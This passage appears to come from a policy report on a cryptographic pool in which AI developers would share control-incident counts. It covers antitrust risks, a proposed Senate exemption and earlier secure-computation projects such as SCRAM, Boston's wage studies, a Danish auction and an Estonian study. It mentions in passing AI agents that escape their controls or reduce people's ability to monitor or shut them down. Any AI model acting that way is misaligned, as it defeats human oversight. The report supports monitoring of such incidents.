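Secure aggregation keeps rivals from seeing one another's figures, as they would in a direct exchange. Compared with an honest trustee that publishes the same total, it changes only the evidence available to investigators. Some of that evidence would help the developers, since published code could show that the system was built to release only totals. But once the operators had deleted their shares, nobody could show from the pool's own records what any company had submitted or that F had stayed below a limit, so investigators would have to turn to the developers' logs. They would also have to trust that the operators had never combined the shares.

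### What lawyers and officials say about AI safety cooperation

Felstead lists sharing information about incidents and near misses among the forms of cooperation that could make AI safer, and thinks legal uncertainty can deter companies even from projects that would survive a challenge. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for an exemption from the usual limits on competitors working together, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane said days later that his company saw no need for a waiver, Claims Journal reported.

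Officials have been hostile to an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption, though he called this a personal opinion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

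Nearly all of this argument concerns a joint slowdown. An agreement to delay releases limits what customers can buy, and courts might condemn it without weighing its benefits. Publishing an incident total, by contrast, leaves every company free to release what it likes. The developers would lose that advantage if they agreed, for example, that all six would pause whenever the pooled rate passed 0.8. The pool's rules should exclude any such agreement and let each company decide alone how to respond.

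A bill in the U.S. Senate would cover both activities. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July 2026 by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would exempt exchanges of information about listed AI security risks. One of these risks is that an AI system substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or switch it off, so counts of control incidents should qualify. Agent-hours are less certain to qualify because the bill excludes price and cost information, and a rival's hours would help to estimate its computing costs. However, a total for six companies reveals little about any one of them.

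The companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any part of the exchange serving another purpose was insubstantial. Recipients would also need internal controls on how they used the information. If A advertised that its incident rate was below the industry's, a plaintiff could argue that the pool was partly for marketing.

Developers can't rely on the bill yet. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress was still working on the bill in early December. The exemption is modelled on a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, whose protections last only until 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).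 While it is in force, the 2015 law probably protects a search for attackers' network addresses that several developers have seen, but it is much less likely to cover a count of agents that escaped their controls.

The developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. Just Security calls this procedure too slow for urgent security work because it often takes months, but the developers would need months anyway to agree on definitions and operators. They could also notify the government under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. For qualifying joint research, the Act guarantees review under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. It excludes exchanges of sales or cost information that the project doesn't reasonably require, so the developers would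 have to explain why they needed agent-hours to calculate a rate.

Neither step would prevent a private lawsuit. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that in September 2026 plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers. Lawyers in such a case would probably want the minutes of every meeting where the developers discussed a pool, and those minutes would matter more to the case than the encryption.

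## What happened when other organisations pooled confidential figures

Several times since 2008, organisations unwilling to show one another their records have used cryptography to calculate a joint result. None of these projects used Prio, but their organisers faced many of the practical problems an AI safety pool would face. The closest precedent began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where researchers persuaded a few large companies to add up what cyberattacks had cost them.

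### Security failures at seven companies

*SCRAM* (De Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) describes MIT's Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement system. Seven companies supplied data for the first trial. They averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue, according to Finadium. Each company described its defences and listed all its losses from cyberattacks over two years, along with the defensive failures that led to them (Help Net Security, *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*).

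SCRAM uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them:

1. Each company fills in a spreadsheet with the same layout, encrypts it and sends it to a central server. It keeps a secret key of its own.
2. The server adds up the matching cells of all the spreadsheets. The totals are still encrypted.
3. Every company applies its key to the encrypted totals. Nobody can read them until the last company has done so.

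A company could protect its figures by guarding its own key, and any company could block the result by refusing to unlock it. The same would be true if six developers each ran a server. But a company asked to unlock an encrypted number also needs a way to check that it is a total and not one company's record. Most participants would probably have trusted MIT on this.

*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022), a paper on a rival design, calls SCRAM a relatively simple prototype. Staff had to enter the data by hand on computers with no network connection, the system could only count and add, and one company formatted its data wrongly. That mistake may explain why Finadium reports seven companies and 50 incidents, while Vumetric's *MIT scientists unveil cybersecurity aggregation platform to gauge effective measures* (2020) reports 49 incidents and says the comparison of 171 security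 measures covered only six companies.

The trial still gave the companies useful findings. Their most expensive failures included letting in malware, losing track of hardware and managing logs badly. All of them said they blocked unauthorised network ports (the numbered channels through which computers communicate), yet attacks through such ports caused large losses. A questionnaire about defences would have given every company full marks, and only the loss figures suggested that some defences were weaker than reported. An AI pool could similarly compare what developers say about their monitoring with how it performs in drills.

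Every participant gave the same answer about ports, so the combined result revealed what each had said. This did little harm because the answer reflected well on them. The MIT team wanted more data for the next round, partly to make it less likely that someone could work out the cost of an unusual incident from the totals.

### More companies, fewer incidents

*Mind the Gap* (Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues) reports another run of SCRAM, with 25 American companies that all belonged to the same industry group for sharing security information. The companies rated themselves on 22 controls, such as backups and staff training, and reported incidents that had cost them more than $5,000 between January 2021 and June 2023.

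The number of companies more than tripled, but the number of incidents fell to four, spread across three companies. The total loss was $580,000, and the rate was 4/(25 × 2.5) = 0.064 incidents per company per year. If incidents occur independently, four incidents are consistent with an underlying rate of about 0.017 to 0.16.

In the first trial the companies had about 3.6 incidents each per year, more than 50 times the later rate. This doesn't mean that security had improved, because the earlier companies were about 26 times larger by average revenue and had listed all their losses instead of only those above $5,000.

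Reynolds and colleagues call the lack of standard definitions one of the main challenges in this field, and their own list of variables contains an example. They counted incidents that cost more than $5,000, but the lowest of their five loss bands ran from $1,000 to $5,000, so a company with a $3,000 loss could reasonably have reported it or left it out.

The participants had expected much larger losses. Several suggested, plausibly, that companies willing to spend time on such a project also have the best security. Some of the 22 companies that reported no incident may also have missed one or chosen not to disclose it. MIT couldn't tell these explanations apart because it couldn't see any individual company's figure.

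The researchers could not clean the data either, as they would in an ordinary survey. The platform checked each company's file before upload, but such a check can only catch mistakes in form. A pool of AI developers could add more checks to the software on each developer's own computer without weakening privacy. When developer D entered 13 incidents by mistake instead of 1, the software could have compared D's rate with last quarter's pooled rate and prompted D to check whether it had included near misses. A developer could still ignore the warning, but it would help catch honest mistakes, which are probably more common than lies.

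### What four incidents gave away

Reynolds and colleagues needed the size of the largest loss to build a model of cyber risk. They knew the total and the band that each company's loss fell into. One loss was between $5,000 and $50,000, and two were between $50,000 and $500,000. They assumed the two smaller losses were $50,000 each and subtracted them from the total, which left $480,000. They then used $450,000 to allow for the uncertainty.

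An outsider with the same results can be certain only that the largest loss was between $265,000 and $500,000. But if the second company had lost $100,000, it could subtract its own figure and work out that the largest loss was between $430,000 and $475,000. It would then know another company's loss to within about 5 per cent.

Magrefty studied this problem systematically in *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis supervised by three of SCRAM's own researchers. The analysis used linear programming, which treats each company's figures as unknowns and each published result as a constraint on them, to find the highest and lowest value that each figure could have. Magrefty concluded that SCRAM's results did not protect the participants adequately and that existing privacy techniques didn't work well on such small groups.

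Magrefty proposed two remedies. One turns each number into a series of yes-or-no questions, some of which the companies answer at random. The other groups similar values into clusters and publishes only a summary of each cluster. According to the abstract, both balance privacy and usefulness. But with six developers and one total, random answers would have the same problem as any other noise, and there would be few similar values to group.

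The analysts also had to rely on guesses because there were so few incidents. They weighted the 22 controls by the losses that companies blamed on them, so "evaluate employee skills" received 42 per cent of the weight because companies attributed $325,000 in losses to it. They then assumed that the largest loss belonged to a company with security 30 per cent below average. Their formula gives a loss of about $611,000 for a typical incident at such a company, although the paper gives $778,917. Both figures are higher than the total losses all 25 companies reported over two and a half years.

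Reynolds and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a little real data is better than none. That is fair for a company deciding how much to spend on backups, but a government regulating AI agents based on four incidents would need to be much more careful.

### Marking one's own work

MIT also used the platform with local governments. Baral, Reynolds and colleagues, in *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking*, analysed data from 83 municipalities. Weitzner (2024), in *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*, a set of lecture slides by one of SCRAM's founders, counts 84 and compares their answers with an insurance survey of 215 respondents:

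| Defence | Adoption in the SCRAM survey (%) | Adoption in the insurance survey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | 72 | 24 |
| Staff training | 78 | 35 |
| Software that detects attacks on individual computers | 69 | 41 |

Weitzner warns that the surveys used different methods and aren't directly comparable. The municipalities that joined SCRAM may also have had better security than most. But the gap is large enough that some of them may have rated themselves too generously, and no one could look at individual answers to check.

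None of the SCRAM participants had an obvious reason to lie, since the main benefit was to compare themselves privately with their peers. Weitzner's proposed use of the data could give them one. Under the proposal, the law would protect an organisation from liability after a cyberattack if it had set aside enough money to cover its expected losses, as calculated from its peers' figures and its own defences. If every organisation under-reported its losses, each would have to set aside less. An AI pool would face the same problem if a regulator used its average to decide how safe a developer has to be.

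### Wages in Boston

The Boston project has lasted longer. In 2013 the city's mayor pledged to end the pay gap between men and women, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Secure MPC Webinar Notes* (2019). The new Women's Workforce Council asked employers to sign a pledge and contribute their payroll data.

Lapets (2018), who helped build the system at Boston University, raises the familiar objections to having a trusted third party add up the data, and notes that the third party might also have wanted payment for taking on the liability. The university explains in *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline in the Boston Gender Wage Gap* (2023) that it instead wrote software that splits each employer's figures into many pieces and masks them with random numbers. The Council receives only the combined results.

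A pilot ran in June 2015, about two years after the mayor's pledge. Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity* says the pilot gave the pledge "renewed life". By March 2016 the Council had signed up 110 employers. Brown's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code* reported that the payroll data they later supplied covered 112,600 employees and showed that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned.

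The Council repeats the study every two years. A later round covered 156,000 employees, or 14 per cent of the area's workforce, according to Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science*. By 2023 the Council had reported a 30 per cent fall in the gap. Some of that fall may be due to changes in which employers took part.

Boston University built the platform and also contributed its own salary data. This seems to have mattered little, probably because a university has few competitors among local employers and not much to gain from seeing their payrolls. In a pool of six AI developers, the other five would object if one contributor also ran the system.

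Borman, one of the organisers, said that employers handed over data because the university's platform "ensures against hacking and keeps the information secure". That would describe a well-guarded ordinary database equally well, and it leaves out the method's main benefit, which is that nobody has to see any employer's figures. Managers may have joined because they trusted the university, whether or not they understood the method. AI developers' lawyers would ask harder questions, but their chief executives might also decide based on who invited them to take part.

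In 2025 Massachusetts began using the platform to collect wage data that a new state law requires employers to report. Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* describes the platform as a way for companies reluctant to publish sensitive information to comply with the law. A legislature could likewise require AI developers to contribute their incident counts to a pool. This would be less intrusive than making them give the counts to a regulator, and the organisers would not have to persuade developers to join.

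### A Danish auction and Estonian tax records

In Denmark, several thousand farmers grew sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only sugar producer, under contracts they could trade with one another. ERCIM News' *Trading sugar beet quotas* describes the plan for a double auction, in which farmers state how much they would buy or sell at different prices and a computer finds the price at which supply best matches demand. If Danisco had seen the bids, it would have learned a good deal about the farmers' finances.

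The farmers didn't fully trust one another to run the auction. Danisco wanted some control because the contracts could serve as security for farmers' debts to it. *World's first commercial use of multi-party computation*, by Partisia, which sells the technology, says a consultancy was also unsuitable because everything would have depended on it. So Danisco, the growers' association and a research project called SIMAP each ran one of three computers.

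In January 2008 the three computers processed about 2,400 bids without decrypting them. They then decrypted only the price and the list of buyers and sellers, according to Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008). Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues call this computation the first large-scale practical use of such methods in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*.

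The growers' association had a strong interest in keeping the bids from Danisco, which had a strong interest in seeing them. An AI pool could try to copy this arrangement by letting the developers choose one operator and the people who want the statistics, such as insurers, choose the other. The developers would then rely mainly on one operator, but it would be one they had chosen. The auction is a poor guide to whether developers would report honestly, because a farmer who submitted a false bid risked buying or selling at a bad price, whereas a developer that submits a false count loses nothing unless someone catches it.

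Statisticians in Estonia wanted to know whether students who worked during their studies were less likely to graduate on time. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes a study that linked tax records from the Tax and Customs Board with education records from the ministry. The main obstacle was data protection and tax secrecy law. The usual solution was to remove any group of fewer than three students before analysis, but Bogdanov (2015) reported that this would have excluded 54 per cent of master's students and 78 per cent of doctoral students.

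The researchers used Sharemind, a secure computation platform from the company Cybernetica. In January 2014 the Estonian Data Protection Agency issued a decision on it, which a Sharemind presentation lists among the project's "legal breakthroughs". The study followed in 2015. In *Using k-anonymization for registry data*, Anspal, Kaska and Seppo (2017) compared k-anonymization with secure computation on data about computing students and found substantial differences in the estimated employment rates. Few other projects have tested whether the cryptography gave better results than the ordinary method. Cybernetica's *Sharemind powers pairing sensitive data in new CentAR study* reports that statisticians have since used Sharemind again, to study the education of children with special needs.

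An AI pool would gain less from this advantage. With Sharemind, the statisticians could include small groups in the calculation because the published results described large numbers of students, but a result published from six developers' figures would itself describe a small group.

### How close these cases are to six AI developers

The projects differ most in what a contributor could gain by submitting a false figure:

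| Project | Contributors | What they pooled | Who ran or organised it | Gain from a false figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRAM, first trial | 6 or 7 large companies | Defences and about 50 incidents | MIT | Little, since the results served mainly for private comparison |
| SCRAM, second company trial | 25 companies | Defences and 4 incidents | MIT, with an industry group | Little |
| Boston wage studies | 110 employers signed up by March 2016 | Payroll data | Boston University and the Council | Some, if an employer wanted the city's gap to look smaller |
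| Danish auction | Farmers, with about 2,400 bids | Offers to buy and sell contracts | Danisco, the growers' association and a research project | Usually none, and possibly a loss |
| Estonian study | 2 government bodies | Tax and education records | Researchers, using Sharemind | None, since officials had collected the records for other purposes |
| AI safety pool in the example | 6 developers | 23 control incidents and agent-hours | Nobody yet | A better-looking industry, or a better-looking developer |

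SCRAM's first trial is similar to the AI pool in size and subject. It is good evidence that a few large companies will let researchers add up their security failures. But MIT did not name the companies, and thousands of others are the same size, whereas everyone would know which six developers were in an AI pool. If somebody worked out that one of them had had nine incidents, newspapers would quickly report it.

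The companies in the first trial also had a practical reason to be accurate, because the results showed them which defences to spend money on. AI developers would have a similar reason if the pool helped them fix their controls, but a total of incidents would help much less than SCRAM's list of costly failures did. With only 23 incidents, the pool could not safely publish such a list.

In each of these projects, someone who didn't compete with the contributors brought them together. Universities did this for the MIT and Boston projects, and a mayor's backing also helped in Boston. The MIT researchers chose companies large enough to assign staff to help design the questions and collect the answers. That work would probably take AI developers longer than the cryptography. METR has the right expertise for it, and its curiosity about individual developers would be less of a problem if it wrote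 the definitions and other organisations ran the servers.

Recruiting the first participants may be harder among AI developers than it was for MIT. Help Net Security reports that many of the companies MIT approached were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing their own data. MIT could start with seven companies and return to the others later, but if two of six AI developers wait, the pool will be too small to be worth joining.

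They could get round this by starting with a figure that none of them minds revealing, such as the number of monitoring drills each has run. Everyone could then see the software work, make their first formatting mistakes and argue over a definition before anyone had to submit an incident count.
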